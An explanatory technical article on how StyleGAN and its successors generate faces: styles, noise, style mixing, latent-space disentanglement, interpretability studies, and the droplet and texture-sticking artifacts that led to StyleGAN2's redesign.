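A style changes the relative strength of the feature maps that enter the next convolution. For example, two normalised 2×2 maps might hold −1, −1, 1, 1 (stronger at the bottom) and −1, 1, −1, 1 (stronger on the right). If we ignore the noise and assume the next convolution simply adds the maps, scales of 3 and 1 give −4, −2, 2, 4, which varies mainly from top to bottom, while scales of 1 and 3 give −4, 2, −2, 4, which varies mainly from left to right.

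If the first style is ten times stronger, with scales of 30 and 10, the sum becomes −40, −20, 20, 40. The next normalisation turns it into about −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26, the same values as with scales of 3 and 1, and the next style then sets a new mean and spread. Karras and colleagues describe this effect when they write that each style controls only one convolution before the next AdaIN overrides it.

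The pattern itself survives, however. If the styles at 4×4 produce a head turned to the left, later layers add detail to a head in that pose. A coarse style can therefore affect the whole portrait, but only through the pattern it passes on.

Normalisation also makes it possible to combine styles from different faces. According to the StyleGAN2 paper, *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, a style may amplify some feature maps tenfold or more, and without a correction the later layers could not process the result properly. Removing normalisation would have improved FID slightly but sacrificed control over separate scales. However, normalisation caused droplet-shaped flaws in the images, so NVIDIA's team eventually replaced it with a gentler method.

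### Noise for hair, stubble and pores

The exact positions of hairs, freckles and pores can vary without changing how a portrait looks, as long as their distribution is right. A traditional generator has to compute these positions from the latent code, its only input, which uses up capacity and often leaves visible repeating patterns. StyleGAN instead gives each layer a fresh grid of random numbers, one per pixel, and adds it to every feature map with a learned weight. The weights start at zero, so the noise has an effect only where training changes them. For one portrait, the grids for all 18 layers hold about 2.8 million numbers, compared with 512 in the latent code $z$.

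To see what the noise does, Karras and colleagues held the latent code fixed, generated the same face with 100 different sets of noise, and measured how much each pixel varied. The hair, the silhouette and parts of the background varied most, and the reflections in the eyes varied somewhat. The person's identity and pose stayed the same. Without noise, the faces looked featureless and painterly. Noise in the layers up to 32×32 produced large curls of hair and larger background features, and noise in the finer layers added small curls and skin pores.

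Styles and noise control different aspects of the image because they act on feature maps differently. A style applies one scale and one offset to the whole map, so it can turn an entire head consistently. Noise values are independent at each pixel, so if the generator used them to control pose, the left and right sides of the head could turn in different directions, and the discriminator would penalise the result. Training therefore favours using noise for details that can vary locally.

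But the architecture allows the noise to be used in other ways. In a similar test with 100 sets of noise, *On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes identity and pose as less affected rather than unaffected. In experiments in *One Model to Reconstruct Them All* (2020), deliberately chosen noise could control the content of an image and the colours of individual pixels. The claim that noise does not change identity therefore holds for random noise, which is what the generator receives in normal use.

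The effect of the noise also depends on the training images. In StyleGAN's pictures of cats, it affected the position of the paws as well as the fur. In its pictures of cars, it changed the headlamps and background but never seemed to rotate the wheels.

### Mixing the styles of two faces

Since every layer has its own style, a user can compute some of the styles from one $w$ and the rest from another. Karras and colleagues trained the network for this with a method they called mixing regularisation. For 90% of the images generated during training, they drew two latent codes, ran both through the mapping network, and picked a random crossover point. Layers before that point used the first $w$, and those after it used the second. This stops the network from relying on neighbouring styles coming from the same code.

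They then tested networks trained with different shares of mixed images by generating images from up to four codes, with random crossover points. The table gives each network's FID on FFHQ.

| Codes per test image | No mixing in training | 50% mixed | 90% mixed | All mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.40 | 4.83 |
| Two | 8.22 | 6.10 | 5.11 | 5.17 |
| Three | 12.88 | 8.71 | 6.88 | 6.63 |
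| Four | 17.41 | 11.61 | 9.03 | 8.40 |

For faces generated from four codes, mixing 90% of the training images nearly halved the FID, from 17.41 to 9.03, without harming faces made from one code. Mixing every training image lowered the FID slightly further for three or four codes but made single-code faces worse. At 90%, the FID for four codes was still about twice that for one, so heavily mixed faces matched the photographs less well. Some probably combine features that rarely occur together in FFHQ.

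To show what each group of layers controls, the team generated two faces, A and B, and replaced some of A's styles with B's.

| Styles copied from B | Layers | What the new face takes from B |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse (4×4 and 8×8) | 1–4 | Pose, face shape, general hair style, eyeglasses |
| Middle (16×16 and 32×32) | 5–8 | Smaller facial features, hair style, whether the eyes are open |
| Fine (64×64 to 1024×1024) | 9–18 | Mainly the colour scheme and fine texture |

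If image B shows a person wearing glasses and looking to one side, copying its coarse styles to image A adds the glasses and the sideways pose but keeps A's eye colour, hair colour and lighting.

These descriptions come from looking at example images, but measurements in *InterFaceGAN* (2020) broadly support them. That study moved $w$ in a direction associated with one attribute at only some layers, then scored the results. The pose edit had an effect of 0.51 when applied to all layers, 0.42 when applied only to the two 4×4 layers, and 0.00 when applied only to the ten layers from 64×64 upward. Eyeglasses depended mostly on the layers at 4×4 and 8×8, gender on those at 8×8, smiles on those at 8×8 and 16×16, and age on those from 8×8 to 32×32. The ten finest layers barely affected any of the five attributes.

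Coarse and middle styles thus both affect smiles and age. *StyleRig* (2020) likewise found that both groups control expression. It also found that the coarse styles contain information about identity as well as pose, so copying them to turn a head will probably change the person too. *StyleRig* added a separate network to control pose, expression and lighting individually, which swapping whole groups of styles cannot do.

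Keeping the coarse styles fixed doesn't guarantee that a face will still look like the same person. In *Toward individual-level calibration in affect recognition with perceptual adjustment queries* (2026), researchers converted photographs of real people into StyleGAN codes, froze the coarse layers, and changed only the finer ones to vary the expression. The resulting faces still looked noticeably different from the originals. Some of that difference may have come from the conversion, which is rarely exact.

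Part of the separation between scales seems to come from the architecture, and mixing regularisation makes it cleaner. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, which introduced StyleGAN3, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) switched the regularisation off and inspected many mixed images. Obviously broken images remained rare, but the controls were less cleanly separated. For instance, masculine or feminine features did not reliably come from just one of the two faces. This result does not contradict the original network's poor scores without mixing regularisation, because StyleGAN3's generator was substantially redesigned and the team judged the images by eye.

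### Which changes improved the scores

Karras and colleagues built StyleGAN from Progressive GAN one change at a time and recorded the lowest FID that each version reached during training.

| Setup, each row adding to the one above | FFHQ | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 8.04 | 7.79 |
| Tuning, including smoother resizing | 5.25 | 6.11 |
| Mapping network and styles | 4.85 | 5.34 |
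| Traditional input removed | 4.88 | 5.07 |
| Noise inputs | 4.42 | 5.06 |
| Mixing regularisation | 4.40 | 5.17 |

Tuning the old design gave the largest drop in FID on both datasets. On FFHQ, it accounted for 2.79 of the 3.64-point total improvement, about 77%. The tuned version smoothed the feature maps whenever it resized them. On FFHQ, the team also replaced the Wasserstein loss with the $\log D$ version plus the $R_1$ penalty, and extended training from 12 to 25 million images because the new loss kept improving for longer. The table does not separate these effects. On CelebA-HQ, where the team kept the Wasserstein loss, tuning still lowered FID by 1.68.

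The style-based changes improved FID less, and their effects differed between the datasets. Adding the mapping network and styles lowered FID by 0.40 on FFHQ and 0.77 on CelebA-HQ. Removing the traditional input helped only on CelebA-HQ. Noise helped on FFHQ but made almost no difference on CelebA-HQ. Mixing regularisation slightly worsened the CelebA-HQ score. Each setup has only one score per dataset, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

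The mapping network may explain most of the gain in the third row on FFHQ. When the team put an eight-layer mapping network in front of the tuned traditional generator, without any styles, FID fell from 5.25 to 4.87, close to the 4.85 reached with the mapping network and styles together. The styles did, however, make it possible to control each scale separately.

Shortly before StyleGAN, *On Self Modulation for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Chen, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) provided independent evidence that sending the latent code to many layers helps. Its method used the code to adjust a generator's intermediate feature maps, without a separate space like W or noise inputs. FID fell by 5% to 35%, and results improved in 124 of the 144 settings tested.

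The benefit of noise is less consistent. *Disentangled Image Generation Through Structured Noise Injection* (2020) reports an FID for StyleGAN at 256×256 of 10.73 with noise and 10.40 without. Karras and colleagues removed the noise inputs from StyleGAN3 because noise ties details to fixed pixel positions. On less tightly aligned FFHQ faces, also at 256×256, removing them changed FID from 4.79 to 4.54, which they regarded as roughly neutral. However, they suspected that the lack of noise hurt their beach images, which had less varied scene layouts than StyleGAN2's. Noise may matter more at 1024×1024, where a face has more fine detail to vary, but these tests don't show whether it does.

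Karras and colleagues kept much of Progressive GAN, including its minibatch sizes and equalised learning rate. They also kept its discriminator design, except that they added smoothing before each reduction in size. They dropped pixelwise normalisation from the synthesis network, since AdaIN now kept the signals under control. Progressive growing remained but started at 8×8 instead of 4×4. On FFHQ, training reached 1024×1024 after 8.4 million images and stayed there for about two-thirds of the run. The whole run took about a week on eight V100 cards.

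Karras and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the traditional generator was "in every way inferior" to a style-based one. From the tuned baseline to the version with noise, FID improved by 16% on FFHQ and 17% on CelebA-HQ, and a mapping network alone supplied a good part of the FFHQ gain. Huang and colleagues outscored StyleGAN2 with a simplified network that has no mapping network, styles, noise inputs or mixing. They acknowledged that their network was unsuitable for direct use in image editing because it lacked the features that make StyleGAN's faces easy to control.

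## What the latent space and internal features encode

Style mixing showed which of StyleGAN's layers control pose, facial features and colour, but not how a single latent code specifies, say, an older woman with glasses. Researchers have since looked for such attributes in the codes and the feature maps, and some of their results support stronger claims than others. If a simple formula can predict from the code whether a face will have glasses, the code contains that information in an accessible form. The generator also uses the information if shifting the code in the direction that raises the formula's prediction adds glasses to the face. But a search that finds a code for almost any picture, even of things absent from the training data, may show only that the generator is flexible.

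### How a missing combination bends Z

Karras and colleagues call a latent space disentangled when it consists of linear subspaces that each control one factor of variation. One direction would lengthen the hair and change nothing else, and another would make the face more masculine. In an entangled space, a single direction changes several attributes at once, or the direction that changes a given attribute depends on the starting point.

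Z cannot be fully disentangled if the training photographs lack some combination of attributes. The StyleGAN paper's example is a dataset without long-haired men. Suppose the other three combinations of sex and hair length are equally common, and one coordinate of the code controls masculinity while another controls hair length. A quarter of random codes would then produce long-haired men, which the discriminator would learn to reject. Because the codes are drawn from a fixed normal distribution, the generator still receives that quarter and must map it to the other three kinds of face. Each kind then fills a third of Z instead of a quarter, so the boundaries between them bend. A straight line from a short-haired man toward longer hair ends up in the region of female faces.

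W does not have this problem, because the mapping network determines where its outputs fall. The network can leave the region for long-haired men almost empty and keep both attributes on straight axes. Karras and colleagues expected training to favour this arrangement, since realistic images should be easier to generate from a disentangled code. But nothing in the objective directly rewards straight axes, so they devised two measures to check whether training had produced them.

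### Perceptual path length

If we move in a straight line between two codes in an entangled space, features that neither face has can appear halfway. Perceptual path length measures how quickly the picture changes along the way. In W it is

$$l_W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\big(g(w_t),\, g(w_{t+\epsilon})\big)\right]$$

Here $w_t$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from one random W code to another, $g$ is the synthesis network, and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. The distance $d$ compares two images using features from an object-recognition network, weighted to agree with human judgements of similarity. The team cropped the images to the face and averaged over 100,000 samples. In Z, where all codes have the same length, they moved along an arc instead of a straight line.

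Since $d$ grows with the square of the change, the formula divides it by $\epsilon^2$. A score of 200 therefore means that a step of 0.0001 produces an average distance of 0.000002. The square also exaggerates differences between generators. The traditional generator scored 412.0 in Z, and the style-based generator with noise inputs scored about half that, 200.5, in W, but the typical rate of change (the square root of the score) fell by only about 30%.

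| Generator on FFHQ | Space | Path length, whole path | Path length, endpoints only | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Style-based, no noise inputs | W | 446.2 | 376.6 | 3.61 |
| Noise inputs added | W | 200.5 | 160.6 | 3.54 |
| 90% mixing added | W | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |

Karras and colleagues also measured perceptual path length at the endpoints alone, because a straight line in W can cross regions that the mapping network never maps to, where images may be poor.

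W alone did not shorten the path. Without noise inputs, the whole-path score in W was 446.2, worse than the traditional generator's 412.0 in Z. Noise probably helps because the exact positions of hairs no longer depend on the code, so they don't shift when the code changes. A version of the finished generator with no mapping network, and so no W, scored 283.5 in Z, which accounts for most of the improvement from 412.0 to the finished network's 234.0.

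Path length also rose during training while FID improved, and both trends continued after the network had reached full resolution. Karras and colleagues concluded that the better FID came with a more entangled representation. Path length does not measure image quality, since a collapsed generator that made the same face from every code would score a perfect 0.

### Linear separability

The second measure tests whether a flat boundary can divide the codes by attribute. Karras and colleagues trained 40 classifiers on CelebA-HQ's labels, one for each attribute. For each attribute they generated 200,000 faces, labelled them with the classifier, and kept the half about which it was most confident. They then fitted a linear support vector machine, a method that finds a flat boundary between two groups of points, to the codes. The score is

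$$\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i \mid X_i)\right)$$

where $X_i$ is the side of the boundary on which a code falls, $Y_i$ is the classifier's label, and $H$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the side is known. Perfect boundaries would give a score of 1.

The traditional generator scored 10.78 in Z, and the style-based generator with noise scored 3.54 in W. These scores correspond to error rates of roughly 1% and 0.5% if spread evenly over the 40 attributes. Both rates are low, partly because the test leaves out ambiguous faces.

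Separability is better evidence for W than path length, because the score was already 3.61 without noise inputs. It also improved steadily with the depth of the mapping network, from 9.88 with no layers to 6.81 with one, 6.25 with two and 3.79 with eight. With an eight-layer mapping network in front of the traditional generator, W scored 6.52 while Z deteriorated to 170.29, so the mapping network allowed Z to become very tangled while W stayed orderly. However, separability only tests whether a boundary can predict an attribute, not whether crossing the boundary changes the face.

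### Truncation, the average face and the "anti-face"

Generators tend to do badly on kinds of face that are rare in the training data. Truncation avoids many of these by pulling each code toward the average:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average W code over many random inputs, and $\psi$ sets how much of the deviation from that average to keep. If a coordinate averages 0.2 and is 1.2 for a particular face, $\psi = 0.7$ changes it to 0.9. The same factor applies to every coordinate of every face, so the spread of the codes shrinks to 70%, making truncated faces less varied.

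With $\psi = 0$, every code becomes $\bar{w}$ and gives the same portrait, a sort of average face for FFHQ, though not an average of the photographs' pixels. Karras and colleagues found that this face looked similar in all the networks they trained, and that moving toward it never seemed to cause visible flaws.

A negative $\psi$ puts the code on the other side of the average. With $\psi = -1$, the coordinate in the example becomes −0.8, and the generator produces what the team called the "anti-face". Viewpoint, glasses, age, colouring, hair length and apparent gender often flip. This is consistent with attributes varying roughly linearly around the average, though the team judged these images by eye.

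Karras and colleagues generated their sample images with truncation ($\psi = 0.7$) only in the layers up to 32×32, which left fine detail unaffected. They calculated FID without truncation, so the published samples are probably cleaner than the images used to compute the scores.

### Directions for age, glasses and pose

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, tested whether such boundaries can also control a face. This was the first version of their InterFaceGAN method, and they applied it mainly to Progressive GAN, which has only Z:

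1. They generated 500,000 faces and scored each for smile, age, gender and glasses with a classifier trained on CelebA. They calculated head pose from facial landmarks.
2. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fitted a flat boundary to the codes of 70% of them.
3. They tested the boundary on the other 6,000 faces and on the 480,000 they had not selected.
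4. They took the direction $n$ at right angles to the boundary and edited faces by adding a multiple of it to the code, $z' = z + \alpha n$.

| Accuracy of the boundary | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 clear cases | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| 480,000 other faces | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

The accuracies in the first row are high partly because they cover only extreme cases. Some of the drop in the second row comes from ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones, which the classifier may also mislabel. The 80.1% for glasses is weak because Progressive GAN rarely generated glasses, so always guessing "no glasses" would probably have been more accurate.

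The edits are stronger evidence that the generator uses these directions when it makes a face. Moving a code along the pose direction turned the head smoothly, although the boundary only separated left from right. Moving along the other directions added smiles, glasses or signs of age to faces without them. Shen and colleagues also found a direction for image quality by labelling 4,000 flawed faces by hand, and moving along it repaired some of the flaws.

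Edits that moved a code more than about 5 units from the boundary produced a face that no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one random code in a million lies that far out, so the generator almost never received such codes in training.

The directions also overlap. In Progressive GAN, making a face older tended to make it more masculine, a link that the generator partly inherits from its training data. The cosine between the age and gender directions was 0.49, so one step toward greater age included about half a step toward masculinity. Shen and colleagues removed this component by subtraction:

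$$n_{\text{age}} - (n_{\text{age}} \cdot n_{\text{gender}})\, n_{\text{gender}}$$

Subtracting the age direction's overlap with the gender direction gave a new direction that aged the face and barely affected its gender. In StyleGAN, edits in W were cleaner than edits in Z even without this subtraction, especially over long distances, but subtraction no longer helped. The age direction in W also added glasses, even though it was almost at right angles to the glasses direction, which left almost nothing to subtract.

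More recent work also found W easier to search, though not perfectly disentangled. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) describes a search for StyleGAN3 codes whose images produced nearly the same response in a vision model as a target face. Searches in W converged more stably than searches in Z or among the style values, and produced the faces that looked most like the target. StyleGAN3 generated all the targets, so the test did not cover photographs. *FaceAnonyMixer* (2025), which mixes StyleGAN2 codes to disguise a person's identity, needed extra corrections because the codes did not fully separate identity from other attributes.

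### Switching feature maps on and off

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the feature maps at any layer of the generator contain everything the remaining layers need to draw the picture. They must therefore contain information about any visible object, so reading an attribute from them proves less than it might seem. The researchers instead asked how the network encodes that information.

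Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, showed that a successful readout can mean little. They passed two hidden variables through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network had about 100 features, a linear formula recovered both variables almost perfectly. But a linear formula predicting the random features from the two variables explained only about 20% of the features' variation, compared with 99% in a large network trained to keep its weights small. The experiments did not include GANs, but the warning applies directly to feature maps. It applies less to Shen's result in Z, where the 512 numbers are the generator's raw input rather than a rich set of features computed from something else.

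Bau and colleagues changed the feature maps and observed how the picture changed. They used Progressive GANs trained on images of rooms and churches, not portraits. First they looked for feature maps that were strong wherever a certain object appeared, using a separate network to label the objects in each image. They scored each match by dividing the area where the feature map and the object overlap by the total area they cover together. If a feature map marks 40 pixels, a table covers 50, and 30 are in both, the score is 30/60, or 0.5. The feature map that best matched tables scored 0.34 and responded to tables of different colours, materials and shapes.

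In a generator trained on living-room images, almost none of the first layer's feature maps matched objects. Many in layers 4 to 7 did, and from layer 10 onward most matched materials, edges or colours. With minibatch standard deviation, which helped only modestly in the digit-stacking test, feature maps matched over 40% more different objects, parts and materials.

The researchers then tested cause. For a set of feature maps $U$ and a type of object $c$, they measured

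$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

where $s_c$ records whether the object appears at a given place, $x_{\text{on}}$ is the image with the chosen feature maps forced to a high value there, and $x_{\text{off}}$ is the image with them set to zero. If trees appear in 60% of cases with the maps on and 10% with them off, the effect is 0.5, before a correction for how common trees are.

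Bau and colleagues removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms by setting 20 of a layer's 512 feature maps to zero, with the result depending on which 20 they chose. The same method only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. They suggested that the generator cannot produce a conference room without chairs because every conference room in its training data has them. When they activated the maps for doors in pictures of churches, doors appeared on buildings, in a size and style that suited each one, but not in the sky or on trees. Later layers must therefore take the surroundings into account, although the team could not explain how those layers suppress a door in an unsuitable place.

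GAN Dissection found 20 feature maps that caused visible flaws. Setting those maps to zero in images where they were especially active lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random maps left it almost unchanged at 43.17. Human raters found the repaired image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time.

These experiments are good evidence that some internal features cause particular objects to appear, but the evidence is limited to scenes. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) reports a similar intervention on generated monkey faces, in which researchers changed individual style values. Some changes opened the mouth, and others altered the direction or size of the eyes or the shape of the top of the head. The researchers identified these effects by inspecting the images and gave no causal score like Bau's.

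### Recovering the shape of a head

A generator that turns heads realistically might be using information about their three-dimensional shape, even though it has only ever produced flat images. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Do 2D GANs Know 3D Shape?*, tried to extract that shape from StyleGAN2. Their method needs no 3D examples:

1. Start with a generated face and assume that its surface is part of an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere.
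2. Paint the face onto this shape and render it from random viewpoints under random lighting. The results look distorted.
3. Find StyleGAN2 codes that approximate these renderings. Because the generator tends to produce natural faces, its versions keep the new viewpoint and lighting but lose much of the distortion.
4. Fit a new shape that explains all these views of the same face, then repeat the process from that shape, four rounds in all.

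The team measured accuracy on 500 images from BFM, a benchmark built from a 3D face model, using a StyleGAN2 trained on the same kind of image.

| Method | Depth error (×0.01) | Surface angle error |
|---|---|---|
| Same flat surface for every face | 2.723 | 43.22° |
| Average of the true shapes | 1.978 | 22.99° |
| Unsup3d, an earlier method without 3D examples | 0.807 | 16.34° |
| Pan's method from a flat start | 1.021 | 20.46° |
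| Pan's method from an ellipsoid | 0.756 | 14.81° |
| Network trained on the true shapes | 0.419 | 10.83° |

The result is much better than the average head, so the method recovered something about individual faces. An off-centre or lopsided ellipsoid worked nearly as well. Starting from a flat surface increased the depth error by about a third, because a flat surface gives little indication of how a face changes when it turns. The ellipsoid therefore helped, but most of the shape came from the images StyleGAN2 produced.

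StyleGAN2's views of a head must therefore be roughly consistent with a solid object, but they are not fully consistent. Pan and colleagues turned 100 faces from 20 degrees on one side to 20 degrees on the other and used a face-recognition network to measure how much the identity changed. When they rendered the recovered 3D shape, the average change was 28.93 degrees in that network's feature space. When StyleGAN2 generated the turned faces, the change was 39.85 degrees, only slightly better than the 41.17 of GANSpace, an earlier editing method. The explicit 3D model was in the networks that Pan's team added, so their results do not show that StyleGAN2 builds one when it generates an image.

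### Surface normals, depth and lighting

In *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023) made a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms output maps of a scene's properties without changing the generator's weights. For each property, they searched for a fixed offset that would make the generator draw the map when added to the code of any image. They found offsets for depth, surface normals (the direction each surface faces), albedo (the surface's own colour) and shading (the effect of light on it). Each search used about 2,000 generated images, with target maps from existing prediction networks, and took less than two minutes.

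StyleGAN's average error for depth was 0.1019, lower than the 0.1237 to 0.1390 of specialised networks. But the comparison favoured StyleGAN, because the errors were measured against the output of ZoeDepth, the same network that had guided the search for StyleGAN's offset. For surface normals, StyleGAN did worse despite a similar advantage, with an error of 0.0834 against about 0.050.

Two other results are more persuasive. Albedo multiplied by shading should reproduce the original image. StyleGAN's maps came closer to doing this than those of the network that had guided the search, even though the team had searched for the two offsets separately. StyleGAN's normals also stayed nearly constant when the team changed the lighting, as they should, while those of specialised networks shifted by 8 degrees on average.

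Bhattad and colleagues tested whether a suitable offset could make StyleGAN perform almost any operation on its images. They searched for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of a picture and failed to find one. This is only one control, but it makes it less likely that StyleGAN's flexibility alone explains their results.

Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, extended the work to faces. They trained small additions to the layers that turn W codes into styles, amounting to 0.57% of the generator's parameters, instead of an offset. With a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, the recovered surface normals differed from those of a specialised network by 16.93 degrees on average. Depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the reference for 90.74% of pixels. Du and colleagues still did not consider the depth maps high quality, and the percentage may overstate the method's accuracy,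 because FFHQ faces are aligned and similar enough in shape that a generic face might also score well.

The small additions could have learned the task without drawing on what the generator had learned. Du and colleagues tested this by attaching similar additions to a network with random weights, which produced poor results. However, they ran this control only on Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, not on StyleGAN.

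*Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) identified which layers control lighting in a StyleGAN trained on images of rendered objects. The codes for the first six layers mainly determined geometry and illumination, and those for the last seven determined surface properties such as colour. This differs somewhat from what Karras and colleagues reported for StyleGAN's portraits, where they grouped lighting with the colours that stay the same when only the coarse styles change.

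These experiments show that information about shape and light is accessible in the generator with very little or no extra training. But Du and colleagues acknowledged that it is still unknown whether the generator computes a depth map when it makes an ordinary portrait.

### Cats and cars in a face generator

The strongest reason for caution comes from an experiment that tested a face generator on images it should not be able to make. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) searched for codes that would make a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ reproduce 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. Each search adjusted the code over 5,000 steps to reduce the difference from the target, both in pixels and in the features of an object-recognition network.

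Searching in W did not give reasonable results, so the team gave each of the 18 layers its own code. This extended space, called W+, raised the number of adjustable values from 512 to 9,216. Searching in W+ reproduced faces very well, apart from slight smoothing, and gave recognisable and fairly detailed versions of the other pictures.

| Type of picture | Remaining mismatch | Distance of the code from the average face |
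|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.309 | 30.67 |
| Cat | 0.752 | 70.86 |
| Dog | 0.922 | 74.78 |
| Car | 1.390 | 82.53 |
| Painting | 3.530 | 103.61 |

In training, all 18 layers received the same W code, or two codes when mixing was on. The network never encountered a W+ code with 18 different parts, and random sampling would not produce one. Reproducing cats and cars from such codes therefore does not show that the network had learned what they look like. The large distances from the average face fit this explanation.

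Abdal and colleagues blended pairs of codes to test whether the codes were meaningful. The generator produced a convincing face from a code halfway between two faces, but failed to produce a convincing car from one halfway between two cars. Blends between different kinds of picture showed the outlines of human faces. The researchers suggested that the early layers still build something like a face, which the later layers alter until it is unrecognisable. They concluded that "only the embedding of faces is semantically meaningful".

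Training still mattered, since the same search in a network with random weights gave poor results. The later layers seem to have learned edges, textures and colours general enough to draw many things, but what the network had learned about faces depended on their position. A face shifted 140 pixels to the right left a mismatch of 0.782, slightly worse than the average for cat images. This is understandable because the faces in FFHQ are strictly aligned.

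W+ also does little to enforce a complete face. When researchers blanked out the nose in a photograph, the search reproduced the gap instead of filling it in, and the eyes and mouth hardly changed. *Advancing Facial Stylization through Semantic Preservation Constraint and Pseudo-Paired Supervision* (2025) found a related problem when copying the style of reference pictures. Encoding the pictures in W+ caused visible flaws, while encoding them in W preserved both style and content better.

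When researchers test for copying by searching for a latent code that reproduces a photograph, what a match can prove depends on the space they search. A close match in W+ does not prove that the generator stored the photograph.

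## Visible errors and the redesigns they prompted

Faces generated by Progressive GAN and the StyleGAN networks contain recurring errors with different causes. Some came from one component of the generator and disappeared when NVIDIA's researchers replaced it. Others are mismatches between parts of a face, such as eyes that reflect different lights. NVIDIA's redesigns did not directly target these mismatches, and researchers disagree about whether such errors mean that the networks have no model of a head.

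### Droplets and weight demodulation

Most StyleGAN images contain a blob that looks like a water droplet. According to *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, the blob appears in all the generator's feature maps from 64×64 upward, even when it is hard to see in the final image, and grows stronger at each higher resolution. Its persistence was puzzling because the discriminator should have been able to detect such a regular flaw. In perhaps one image in a thousand, the droplet did not form and the image was badly corrupted.

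The team traced the droplet to AdaIN, which normalises each feature map separately and so erases the maps' relative strengths. A spike in a map can counteract this. Suppose a map has 10,000 positions, half holding 1 and half −1. Its standard deviation is 1, so normalisation leaves it unchanged. If one value becomes 1,000, the standard deviation rises to about 10, and normalisation shrinks the other values to roughly a tenth. The height of a single spike can therefore set the strength of the rest of the map. This explanation was a hypothesis, but the droplets disappeared when the team removed the normalisation.

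StyleGAN2 corrects the weights of each convolution instead of its output. Let $w_{ijk}$ be the weight that connects input map $i$ to output map $j$ at position $k$ of the 3×3 grid, and let $s_i$ be the scale that the style gives to input map $i$. The network first multiplies each weight by its scale, $w'_{ijk} = s_i\, w_{ijk}$. If the input maps are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of output map $j$ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Weight demodulation divides by that amount:

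$$w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} {w'_{ijk}}^2 + \epsilon}}$$

If an output map depends on two input maps through single weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and the style's scales are 10 and 5, the scaled weights are 6 and 4. Dividing by $\sqrt{52} \approx 7.21$ gives 0.83 and 0.55. Scales of 20 and 10 give the same result, so a style still sets the balance between maps but cannot increase the signal's overall size. Real feature maps fit the assumption only roughly, so this correction is weaker than AdaIN. But because it does not depend on the maps' contents, a spike in one place no longer changes the scale everywhere else. StyleGAN2's styles also have only scales, with no offsets.

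### Teeth that stay behind when the head turns

When a StyleGAN head turns, the teeth may keep facing the camera. Teeth and eyes can also stay in place while the face moves, then jump to another position. The team attributed this to progressive growing. During training at 64×64, for instance, the 64×64 layers produce the finished image, so they must supply the finest detail that resolution can hold. They keep producing it after they become intermediate layers, and detail that fine cannot shift smoothly by a fraction of a pixel. StyleGAN's intermediate feature maps did contain much more fine detail than StyleGAN2's, though the networks also differ in other ways.

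StyleGAN2 therefore trains at full size from the start. Its generator, a simplified version of Karnewar and Wang's design, turns the feature maps at each resolution into a colour image, enlarges these images and adds them together. Its discriminator has residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. The generator still learned coarse structure first, although nothing forced it to. The low resolutions contributed most of the picture early in training, and the higher ones gradually took over.

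The team tried three generator designs with three discriminator designs, without progressive growing. With the old design for both networks, FID was 4.32, almost the same as the 4.34 reached with growing. Growing was unnecessary by that measure, but perceptual path length more than doubled without it, from 122.5 to 265. The new pair of designs lowered FID to 3.31 and brought path length back to 125.

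The highest resolution still contributed less than the team expected, and the portraits looked like sharpened 512×512 images. The team doubled the number of feature maps at resolutions from 64×64 upward, which corrected much of the problem and increased the generator's size from 25 to 30 million parameters.

### The FFHQ ablation

The ablation reports precision and recall as well as FID and path length. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble the training data, and recall is the share of the training data that the generator can produce.

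| Setup, each row adding to the one above | FID | Path length | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 4.40 | 212.1 | 0.721 | 0.399 |
| Weight demodulation | 4.39 | 175.4 | 0.702 | 0.425 |
| Lazy regularisation | 4.38 | 158.0 | 0.719 | 0.427 |
| Path length regularisation | 4.34 | 122.5 | 0.715 | 0.418 |
| New architecture, no growing | 3.31 | 124.5 | 0.705 | 0.449 |
| Larger networks (StyleGAN2) | 2.84 | 145.0 | 0.689 | 0.492 |

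Lazy regularisation only saves computation, by applying the $R_1$ penalty once every 16 minibatches. Path length regularisation adds a new penalty to the generator's training:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,y}\left(\|J_w^T y\|_2 - a\right)^2$$

Here $J_w$ is the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each number in the code $w$, $y$ is an image of random noise, and $a$ is a running average of the lengths $\|J_w^T y\|_2$. The penalty is smallest when steps of the same size in W change the generated image by the same amount, whatever their direction.

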